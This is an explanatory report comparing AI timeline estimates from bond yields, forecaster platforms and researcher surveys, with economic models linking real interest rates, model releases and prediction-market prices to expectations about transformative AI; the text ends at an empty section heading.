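# Combining market prices, forecaster predictions and expert surveys on AI timelines

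## Three sources of AI timelines and how far apart they are

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as being able to do most human work. People who need a timeline to plan research, draft laws or save for old age usually turn to long-term interest rates, the predictions of experienced forecasters, or surveys of AI researchers, and these three sources give different timelines.

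The interest rates come from US government bonds that protect the holder against inflation. The German investor site AktienCheck, in *US-Anleihen* (2026), relayed a 30-year yield of 3.19% for 23 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the 10-year yield for 2 December. The forecasts come from two sources. The first is Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the Metaculus forecast for February 2026, and Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gives one for 26 July. The second is the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. It put similar questions to a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The group AI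 Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio summarised the latest survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Source | Reported by | Date of reading | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation-linked bonds, 30-year | *US-Anleihen* | 23 Nov 2026 | None: a yearly return above inflation | 3.19% |
| US inflation-linked bonds, 10-year | EconoTimes | 2 Dec 2026 | None: a yearly return above inflation | 2.91% |
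| Metaculus users | 80,000 Hours | Feb 2026 | AGI, on a four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Metaculus users | Metaculus | 26 Jul 2026 | Same | 50% by October 2032 |
| Panel of AI experts | Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | AGI at non-physical work, in the judgment of most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
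| AI researchers | Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI researchers | Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

The earliest and latest medians are more than sixty years apart. The last two rows differ by 56 years even though they come from the same survey, so the choice of source cannot fully explain the spread.

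### What the rows refer to

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. That definition is too vague to forecast without a specific test. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same results gives the standard as "the top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile, so it is somewhat unclear how high a bar the panellists had in mind. The Metaculus test has four conditions. 80,000 Hours considers it too hard because it requires general robotic ability, where progress lags, and too easy because it omits long stretches of independent work and original scientific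 insight, so a model could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

AI Impacts' survey of researchers uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI, and defines it as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its other milestone, full automation of labour, arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so both could be met long before employers replace any workers. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, calls this delay a diffusion gap, measured from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

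Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. It means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, which economists often take to mean economic growth of 30% a year or human extinction. This is arguably the event that matters for interest rates, because people who expect to become much richer or die fairly soon would have less reason to save.

A real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) gives the example of a bond that pays 3% while buyers expect 2% inflation, which makes its real yield about 1%. Buyers of inflation-linked bonds don't have to guess future inflation, because the government adjusts the principal to consumer prices. The US Treasury sold such bonds on 20 August 2026 at a real yield of 2.973%. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield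 of 2.973%* (2026) explains that a buyer earns that much a year above official inflation for 29 and a half years.

These yields rose from −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.40% in December 2022 and 2.73% in May 2026, according to FRED's monthly series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. AI timelines mostly shortened over the same years, but the investors and analysts whom Reuters interviewed attributed the 2026 rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, economic growth and expected increases in central-bank rates. AI matters in these explanations mainly because AI companies are borrowing, and someone could accept them all without having a view on when AGI will arrive.

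A superforecaster is a person chosen for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, uses the word for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and for highly accurate performers from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most qualified through the IARPA tournament. The tournaments concerned geopolitics, so superforecasters have shown skill at short-range political questions, and how far that skill carries over to AGI is an open question.

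### What a median leaves out

Most of the answers in the table are medians. Each median is one point on a curve F(y), the probability that AI of the stated level has arrived by the end of year y. F never falls as y increases, but it may stay below 100% because the event may never happen. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%, and the probability of arrival between two dates is the difference between the values of F at those dates.

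Two people can share a median AI timeline and still disagree widely about the probabilities that matter for a decision. In an invented example, both give a median of 2045, but one gives a 25% chance by 2032 and the other gives 3%. When deciding whether to train for a career that AI might close off by 2032, the first person would see about eight times as much risk as the second.

Real distributions are wide in this way. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the researchers' combined answer gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, only four years after the survey. Someone who remembers only "2047" forgets the 10% chance that would justify preparing early. Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045,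 so even a forecaster with a fairly early median sees a 25% chance that it won't arrive by 2045.

The panel's figures hide something further, because they are conditional medians: the year by which half the probability falls, assuming that the event happens at all before 2100. On that assumption the experts give 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. They also give only 80% to the assumption. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% than 50%. (This is rough, since it multiplies the medians of two separate questions.)

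A distribution also changes as time passes without the event. In another invented case, the chance that the AI arrives is 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance of arrival by 2035 becomes (40 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 25%. This assumes that nothing else has been learned in the meantime, which is unlikely in AI.

Experts also disagree with one another, which is distinct from how uncertain each of them is. 80,000 Hours notes that some researchers in the 2023 round gave dates within a few years, while others gave dates hundreds of years away. Earlier summary plots of the survey showed only a random sample of individual answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* instead shades the band that holds the middle half of respondents' curves, to show how much the experts differ. A combined median of 2047 may be close to the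 views of only a few respondents.

### Outside view and inside view

There are broadly two ways to estimate an AI timeline. Forecasters who take the inside view build a model of AI progress and derive a date from it. Those who take the outside view rely on aggregate indicators and other people's judgments, such as bond yields, pooled forecasts and survey medians. This report is about the outside view, but its appeal is easier to see after looking at the inside view.

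A common inside-view argument starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. That length has grown roughly exponentially, and a forecaster can extend the curve until it reaches tasks of months or years. In November 2026, people who had followed this evidence closely still drew opposite conclusions from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He was replying to the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, and his view was the more cautious of the two. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argued that the extended curves had already failed. He said that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the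 curves predict, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, and that OpenAI's measured task length at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts require.

The main question is whether tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong are representative of ordinary, messy work. Naam has a point that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers. A few months of data from inside two companies is also weak evidence for a long-run growth rate. Outsiders are poorly placed to settle this, so it seems reasonable to ask instead what large groups of informed people believe, or what investors have paid for.

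That still relies on models, because forecasters and researchers mostly reach their own numbers by some inside view, however informal. A pooled median is therefore partly an average of other people's models and may share their errors. It can also be slow to reflect new evidence. Zvi complains that many of the forecasters who shortened their timelines in November were only correcting an earlier failure to take in what the AI companies had been reporting for months. If he is right, readers who relied on those forecasters were behind too. In practice people mix the two views. Alexander argues mainly from trends, but he keeps some probability on very late dates partly because intelligent people he disagrees with expect them.

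### Four possible reasons for the gap

Much of the gap between the sources probably comes from their covering different events. The clearest evidence is the 56-year gap between the two researcher medians, which have the same sample and date and differ only in the question. 80,000 Hours points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks, which makes such a large gap hard to defend as a considered view, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large. AI Impacts found that the HLMI date gets far more coverage than the one for occupations, so reporting makes the respondents look more bullish than they are overall.

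Differences in the event being forecast do not explain the whole gap. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question that used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus, and their median forecast was a 25% chance by the late 2040s. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by 2029, nearly twenty years earlier.

Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in what each group knew. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, and 80,000 Hours adds that they lacked expertise in AI. Metaculus users seem unusually interested in AI, so they may know more, or enthusiasts may be more likely to answer the question. The age of the answers also matters. The researchers answered in December 2024, over 18 months before their answers were published. Even the panel's figures aged quickly. Its experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would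 complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success, but METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The sources also differ in their incentives. A bond investor who misjudges the next thirty years loses money, but almost none of that money depends on AI in particular. A forecaster has a reputation for accuracy to protect. A researcher who answers a survey carelessly loses nothing. The heads of AI companies, who expect AGI within two to five years according to the 80,000 Hours review, have an incentive to attract funding.

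The last candidate is the time horizon. A 10-year bond bought in December 2026 matures in 2036, after the Metaculus median but well before the panel's. The researchers' date for all occupations is four decades after a new 30-year bond would mature. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved soon enough to score, and nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2050.

Readers need a probability for a given year, such as 2039. The Metaculus median implies a chance of AGI by then that is well above one half, while the panel's expert forecasts imply about 20%. The researchers surveyed put the chance of HLMI by 2039 somewhat below one half, but for the automation of all occupations, their 2023 round gave only 10% by 2037. The 30-year yield implies no probability without a model that connects it to expectations about AI. A plain average of these numbers would not be the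 probability of any one event.

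## What interest rates imply about AI timelines

Bond yields are evidence about AI timelines only if some theory connects what people expect of AI with how much they save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed one in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which they have since been revising as an academic paper. They claim that people who expect transformative AI soon have little reason to save, because they expect to be either rich anyway or dead. If enough people thought so, savings would be scarce and real interest rates would rise. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote the post, so they concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away, or that investors were making an enormous mistake.

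### The Ramsey rule

Consider someone choosing between spending one unit of consumption now and lending it for a year at a real interest rate r, which returns e^r units. The returned units are worth less to the lender than units today, for two reasons. People prefer to have things sooner, and may not live to enjoy them later, so they discount a year's delay at a rate ρ, which multiplies the value by e^(−ρ). They will also be richer if their consumption grows at a rate g, and an extra unit matters less to a richer person. Under the utility function that economists usually assume, this multiplies the value by e^(−σg), where σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption even over time. Lending and spending are equally attractive when e^(r − ρ − σg) = 1, which gives

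r = ρ + σg

This is the Ramsey rule. If r were higher, people would lend more and push it back down, and if r were lower, they would borrow more and push it back up.

Chow and colleagues set σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. No real rate in their data ever went above 5%. (In the academic version, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, write the rule as r = ρ + g/σ, so their σ there is the reciprocal of the one used here. At σ = 1 it makes no difference.)

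Extinction risk raises interest rates by raising ρ. If humanity has a probability δ of going extinct within the year, a lender has a 1 − δ chance of living to enjoy the repayment, so ρ rises by −ln(1 − δ), which is close to δ when δ is small. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about 5 percentage points to the interest rate. In the post's more extreme example, someone thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year and otherwise expects their income to stay the same. They would gain by borrowing at any rate below 100%. At 100%, they would break even on average, because they would have a 50% chance of having to repay $20 on a $10 loan.

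Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a realistic calculation has to average over possible dates. Chow and colleagues built a model that does this. They set the yearly chance of arrival at 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, following a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the model, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human ones, and everybody dies. Otherwise growth jumps to 30% a year. The resulting 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible.

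The effect is only three points, even though the technology would push the yearly rate to 31%, because a 30-year bond keeps its full value in every future where the AI doesn't arrive. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply consumption by almost 14, so with σ = 1 a payment at the end of that decade would be worth about a fourteenth as much to its holder. After extinction it would be worth nothing. If AI has a probability p of arriving well before a bond matures in T years, then nearly all the bond's value comes from the futures where it doesn't, which have probability 1 − p. The bond's price drops to about 1 − p of what it would otherwise be, and its yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/T. This approximation is cruder than the model but gives similar results.

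| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate in Chow and colleagues' model | Same assumption as a chance within 30 years | Rise from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points | 15% | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 30% | 1.2 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points | 63% | 3.4 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points | 88% | 6.9 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points | 98% | 13.9 points |

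The last two rows assume that the yearly chance stays the same after the stated date. The shortcut also explains why the chance of misalignment hardly matters. Raising it from 0% to 100% moves the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a bondholder has almost no use for the payment whether or not AI is aligned. A high real rate therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected AI to go well or badly.

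### Yields since 2022

The 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, below even the 2.8% that the model gives without AI. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity, since it leaves out factors such as precautionary saving, which lowers rates. They therefore rely on the differences between the model's results rather than on their levels. Other governments were borrowing at even lower real rates. In autumn 2021, for example, the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%.

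By November 2026 the 30-year US yield had reached 3.19%. If expectations of AI caused the whole rise of 1.6 points since the end of 2022, the shortcut would give a 38% chance of transformative AI within thirty years (1 − e^(−0.48)). But that starting date is arbitrary. The same calculation gives 66% if the rise is measured from the November 2021 average of −0.44%, and 11% if it is measured from the model's own no-AI rate of 2.8%. The right baseline depends on what real rates would be without AI, which can't be determined from the yield alone.

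Many other things could explain the rise. Chow and colleagues attributed the increase during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%, to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Investors blamed the 2026 rise on heavy borrowing. A Reuters columnist also pointed to the oil shock connected with Iran, but thought that spending on AI infrastructure was perhaps a bigger influence. Goldman Sachs put that spending at $7.6 trillion over five years. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers over how AI will affect the long-run real rate, and cite Governor Stephen Miran's argument that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing that rate down.

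*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026) is an interview recorded on 31 March. Its description lists among the topics why Silicon Valley's growth expectations "aren't showing up yet in interest rates". At least one of the three economists therefore seems not to have taken the higher yields of early 2026 as a sign that investors had come to expect short timelines.

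### Growth, danger and saving in the data

The argument depends on expected growth raising real rates, which economists have had trouble showing. Most bonds are not linked to inflation, so researchers have usually estimated expected inflation and subtracted it, which adds a lot of error. The relationship can also reverse over a year or two, because a central bank that sets rates too high slows growth. Chow and colleagues try to avoid both problems by using long-term inflation-linked bonds. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, they find that years with higher real rates tended to come before decades with higher growth. They acknowledge that the overlapping decades are not independent observations, and that many other things, such as ageing populations, changed over the same period.

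The 2023 paper adds professional forecasters' ten-year expectations for 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher, and expected growth accounted for 21% to 27% of the variation in rates. In the much larger sample, which subtracts forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the real rate was only 0.19 points higher for each point of expected growth, and expected growth accounted for about 1% of the variation. When Chow and colleagues used changes instead of levels, their estimates averaged 0.53 points.

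These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the data include only ordinary growth rates, far below 30%. If the 0.53 did hold at 30% growth, 28 extra points of growth would raise the yearly interest rate by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be far beyond anything on record.

It is less clear whether growth *causes* the higher rates. Chow and colleagues said that it does in their 2023 abstract, before they had finished the analysis of patent announcements that was meant to show it. They repeated the claim in their December 2024 abstract, reposted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi describe the finding in the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper more cautiously, as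 a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth. They note that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, mostly found a modest or negative relationship.

The evidence on danger is weaker. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they concern individuals, who can save less without moving a country's interest rate. Studies of saving and the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War would be more relevant, but Chow and colleagues describe them inconsistently. They write in the post that people who feared nuclear war saved less,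 but in the paper that most of the studies point to more saving.

The theory itself also has exceptions. Growth raises rates only if it makes an extra unit of consumption matter less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. For example, if AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, people may value extra money in 2050 as much as they do today and save for it. Extra consumption also keeps its value if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours, since growth that lifts everyone equally leaves them no more satisfied. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions and point out that neither affects the link between extinction risk and rates.

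Uncertainty about growth also weakens the argument, because it lowers interest rates by leading people to save more against bad outcomes. With σ = 1, the rule becomes r = ρ + g − ½Var, where Var is the variance of growth. Year-to-year uncertainty would have to be large to matter much, since it would take a standard deviation of 14 percentage points to cancel one extra point of expected growth. But if people are unsure about the long-run growth rate itself, the errors accumulate over the life of the bond, so the effect is larger for long maturities.

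### Betting on short timelines

Yields reflect informed opinion about AI only if informed people trade on it. Chow and colleagues argue that these people have a strong incentive to do so. When rates rise by one percentage point, a bond loses a percentage of its price roughly equal to its duration, a measure in years of how long the holder waits for the money. The average duration of privately held US government debt was about 4 years, so a 3-point rise would take 12% off a market of $17 trillion, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of the market's sensitivity to rates came from bonds with more than ten years to maturity, so investors who correctly bet against long bonds could gain at least $1 trillion. The same rise would take 60% off the value of a fund of long inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years.

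The bet has done well. A rise of 1.6 points since the end of 2022 lowers the price of bonds with a duration of 20 by roughly 32%, before counting interest and the cost of holding the position. For the reasons given above, this doesn't show that the people who made the bet were right about AI.

An obvious objection to betting against bonds is that investors who are right about AI may gain little or nothing from it. If an unaligned AI kills everyone overnight, bond prices never adjust and the bet never pays. If the investors are already rich when the bet pays, money has lost most of its value to them. The bet pays in useful money if there is a period, perhaps a year or two, after other investors have changed their minds but before the economy has changed. Chow and colleagues think that most people with short timelines should expect such a period. They argue that expecting none requires believing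 both that AI will take off extremely fast and that investors will be very slow to notice. Some people do believe both, and betting against bonds makes no sense for them.

Borrowing avoids the problem, because a person who takes out a long loan at a low rate and spends the money now gains even if no investor ever changes their mind. They expect either to be dead or to find the repayment trivial. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow in this way to pay for AI safety research. But few people can borrow at the US government's rate, and almost nobody can borrow a large multiple of their wealth for thirty years without making payments along the way. Chow and colleagues also warn that someone who bets against bonds may run out of money if yields fall before they rise. The people most convinced of short timelines could therefore probably move yields only a little, even if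 they tried. Large institutions could move yields, but they would first have to be convinced that timelines are short.

A less obvious problem is that money might be worth more after AGI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which each household's share of the new AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. People who expect this have a strong reason to invest beforehand rather than spend everything. Interest rates still rise in the model, with one-year rates reaching 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% when households don't compete for AI labour. The newsletter Blockworks attributes the increase to the race to invest. So the prediction of higher rates doesn't depend entirely on people wanting to spend before AGI arrives.

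### Yields around model releases

Another way to test whether bond yields reflect expectations about AI is to check whether they move when investors learn something about AI. This doesn't require knowing what yields would be without AI. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is early for a reaction to it, although outside testers had access to some of the models in advance.

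Because a release can be disappointing, Andrews and Farboodi sorted the dates by how Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system changed. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later around 13, which they call "slower". Yields fell around the faster releases, although the simple reading of the Ramsey rule predicts a rise, and barely moved around the slower ones.

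With so few dates and so much other news, this could be luck. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and many of those are close enough together for their windows to overlap, so Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects. They then apply two main tests. A permutation test replaces the real dates with random ones from the same year, 5,000 times, and counts how often the random dates produce a movement as extreme as the real one. A time-shift test keeps the spacing between the dates but shifts them all relative to the yields, by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another, but the test must exclude releases after 7 July 2025. The p-values below are corrected for the number of bonds tested.

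| Test | Trading days on each side of the release | All 30 releases | 17 faster | 13 slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 15 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation | 30 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time shift | 15 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time shift | 30 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a movement at least this extreme if releases had no effect. The results for faster releases are fairly strong in the short window and weaker in the long one. Doubling the smaller of the two p-values avoids having to choose a window, and gives 0.014 for faster releases on the permutation test and 0.06 on the time-shift test. A third test compares the size of each Metaculus revision with the size of the yield change. Its corrected p-value is 0.003 for the short window and 0.441 for the long one.

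The finding holds up reasonably well in other respects. Andrews and Farboodi worried that the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, four days before the release of GPT-4, might explain part of it, but leaving out any single date changes little. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates does remove the statistical significance. Yields fell around faster releases in each of the three parts of the sample, including 2025, which is mildly reassuring because their earlier version had already reported the fall using only releases from 2023 and 2024. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, which covers 43 release days, the investment manager PIMCO similarly found that the real rate for the five-year period beginning five years ahead tended to fall around major AI news. Many of the dates are presumably the same, so this is more a check on the method than new evidence.

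The size of the effect is harder to believe. To produce it in a standard model with a single representative investor, the average release would have to lower either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that bonds no longer matter) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these reductions total 1.47 and 2.93 points. Because a chance can't fall below zero, the second explanation requires investors to have started with a yearly chance of nearly 3%, unless it rose again between releases. That alone would account for more than the whole real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find these magnitudes surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

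### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Maresca has since built a model in which AGI lowers interest rates, the opposite of his 2025 result. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when companies adopt AI very quickly.

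The newer model differs in that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who don't own them expect their labour to be worth less, so they save more in safe bonds. The bond yield then reflects the fears of people who expect to lose from AI, even though the economy as a whole is booming.

Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2023, arguing that asset prices roughly follow the views of investors weighted by wealth, so even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend early would dominate prices. They added that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting nearly everyone. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the winners would borrow heavily from everyone else before the boom, which would raise safe rates. If they were content to hold shares, or couldn't borrow enough against future gains, Maresca's result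 would be more plausible. His growth rate of 11% is also well short of the 30% in the definition of transformative AI, so the two models partly describe different events.

Two other explanations account for falling yields without pessimism about growth. In Ricardo Caballero's model, as summarised by Andrews and Farboodi, rich households save a larger share of what they have, so an AI boom that makes them richer creates a glut of savings, which lowers interest rates. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that holders of US government bonds are in effect betting on productivity growth. Faster growth would improve public finances and make the debt safer, so good news about AI should lower its yield.

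The government-debt explanation can be checked against other prices. If US debt had become safer, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen around faster releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell, and the gap between company and government yields did not widen, as it might have if only the government had become a safer borrower. They are cautious about this comparison because AI news may also change how risky the companies look. On balance, the evidence is against safer debt being the main cause, but it doesn't help in choosing between Maresca and Caballero.

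None of these theories explains why yields fell around faster releases without rising around slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases were not bad news. The probability on another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the slower releases, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones. Their explanation seems plausible, but that probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all the evidence comes from the first year of the sample.

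Daniel Björkegren extended an earlier version of the study by separating closed-weight models, which only the developer can run or license, from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. Their main sample contains only labs whose leading models are closed. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open, the fall around faster releases remained but was less significant, roughly as one would expect from his result.

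One possible reading is that closed models concentrate the gains among a few owners, as in Maresca's and Caballero's models, whereas open models spread them widely enough for the Ramsey rule to apply as usual. If so, yields would respond as much to who is likely to benefit from AI as to when it will arrive. This is speculative, because there have been few major open releases, and some may have mattered to investors mainly as bad news for the leading American companies.

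### What a low rate rules out

A narrow version of the case against very short timelines withstands most of these objections. In Chow and colleagues' model, an even chance of transformative AI within five years adds 13 percentage points to the 30-year real rate. With a yield of 3.19%, that would put the rate without AI at about −10%. Even if the true effect were half as large, the rate without AI would be −3%, lower than the UK's in 2021. Investors as a group therefore cannot be expecting AI that will soon either kill everyone or bring most savers 30% growth.

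Market rates for particular future years support the same conclusion. The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*, citing Bloomberg data for 20 May 2026, gives a real rate of about 2% for the five years beginning in 2031. Metaculus users' median date for AGI falls within that period, in October 2032, which corresponds to a yearly chance of arrival of about 11%. If investors shared that timeline and thought AGI would immediately bring explosive growth or extinction, long-term rates would be roughly ten percentage points higher. So investors either expect AGI later than Metaculus users do or expect it to have smaller effects.

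Low probabilities of transformative AI are harder to detect in interest rates. A 10% chance by 2043 adds half a percentage point to the 30-year yield, which moved four times as far during 2022 for reasons that had little to do with AI. A 20% chance adds 1.1 points, which is less than the yield has risen since then. An ageing population or a fall in government borrowing could lower yields enough to hide either effect. The yield on a 30-year bond bought today also provides little evidence about AI that arrives after 2056, when the bond matures, or in the early 2050s, when AI would have only a few years to change the value of the final payment.

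AGI itself could also arrive soon without contradicting the yields. If someone expects AGI in 2030 but thinks it will make its owners very rich while most people's consumption keeps growing at about 2% a year, they have no reason to think a 30-year real yield of 3.19% is too low.

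## What prediction markets and share prices can add

Bonds pay the same amount whether or not AGI arrives, so inferring an AI timeline from their yields requires a model of saving. An event contract looks simpler because it pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. A buyer who pays 30 cents and doesn't mind risk breaks even on average if the event has a 30% chance, so people often read the price as a probability.

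### Prices of distant events

This reading fails for distant events because the buyer pays now and has to wait for the money. If the event has a probability q, the wait is T years and buyers require a yearly return of r, the contract is worth

q / (1 + r)^T

For a 30% chance of AGI within ten years and a required return of 4% a year, this gives a price of 0.30 / 1.48, or about 20 cents. Someone who read that price as the probability would underestimate the chance of AGI by about ten percentage points.

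The price could also be too high. People who bet against AGI buy a No contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen and in this example is worth 0.70 / 1.48, or 47 cents. But a Yes and a No together pay $1, and the exchange holds $1 for each pair, so their prices add up to about $1. Someone who thinks the probability is 30% would therefore buy Yes only below 20 cents, and No only when Yes costs more than 53 cents. At any price in between, they would do better to keep their money in bonds.

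For unlikely events, the error usually makes the probability look too high. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a contract on Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, about whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. No traded at around 96 cents for months, which left about 4 cents for Yes. Traders could think the chance was well below 4% and still not buy No, because a return of 4.2% was too little for locking up their money for most of a year. For an unlikely event, it therefore makes more sense to correct the No price for the delay and subtract the result from 1.

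Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 prediction markets and found that prices were reasonably accurate shortly before a market closed. When events were far off, though, prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones (cited in Maresca 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*).

Paying interest on positions reduces the problem. Kalshi, the other large prediction market, began paying it in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 with 4% on selected long-running contracts. If the interest equals the required return, the contract in the example is worth 30 cents again. At 3% interest it would be worth about 27 cents. The compensation is imperfect because the exchange calculates interest on a position's current value. A trader who spends $500 and sees the price halve earns interest on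 only $250.

Gebele and Matthes estimated the required return from Polymarket contracts whose outcomes were almost certain, and found that it averaged between 3% and 7% a year, depending on which prices they used. Correcting for it removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for such contracts to be more underpriced the longer they had to run. Maresca simulated markets in which language models traded. Lengthening the wait for an outcome from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of error, and paying interest removed about 83% of the effect. Page and Clemen had found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in real markets. Language models may trade more rationally than people do, and many AGI questions take much longer than two years to resolve, so the simulation is better evidence that interest helps than that the problem is small.

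### Prices and average beliefs

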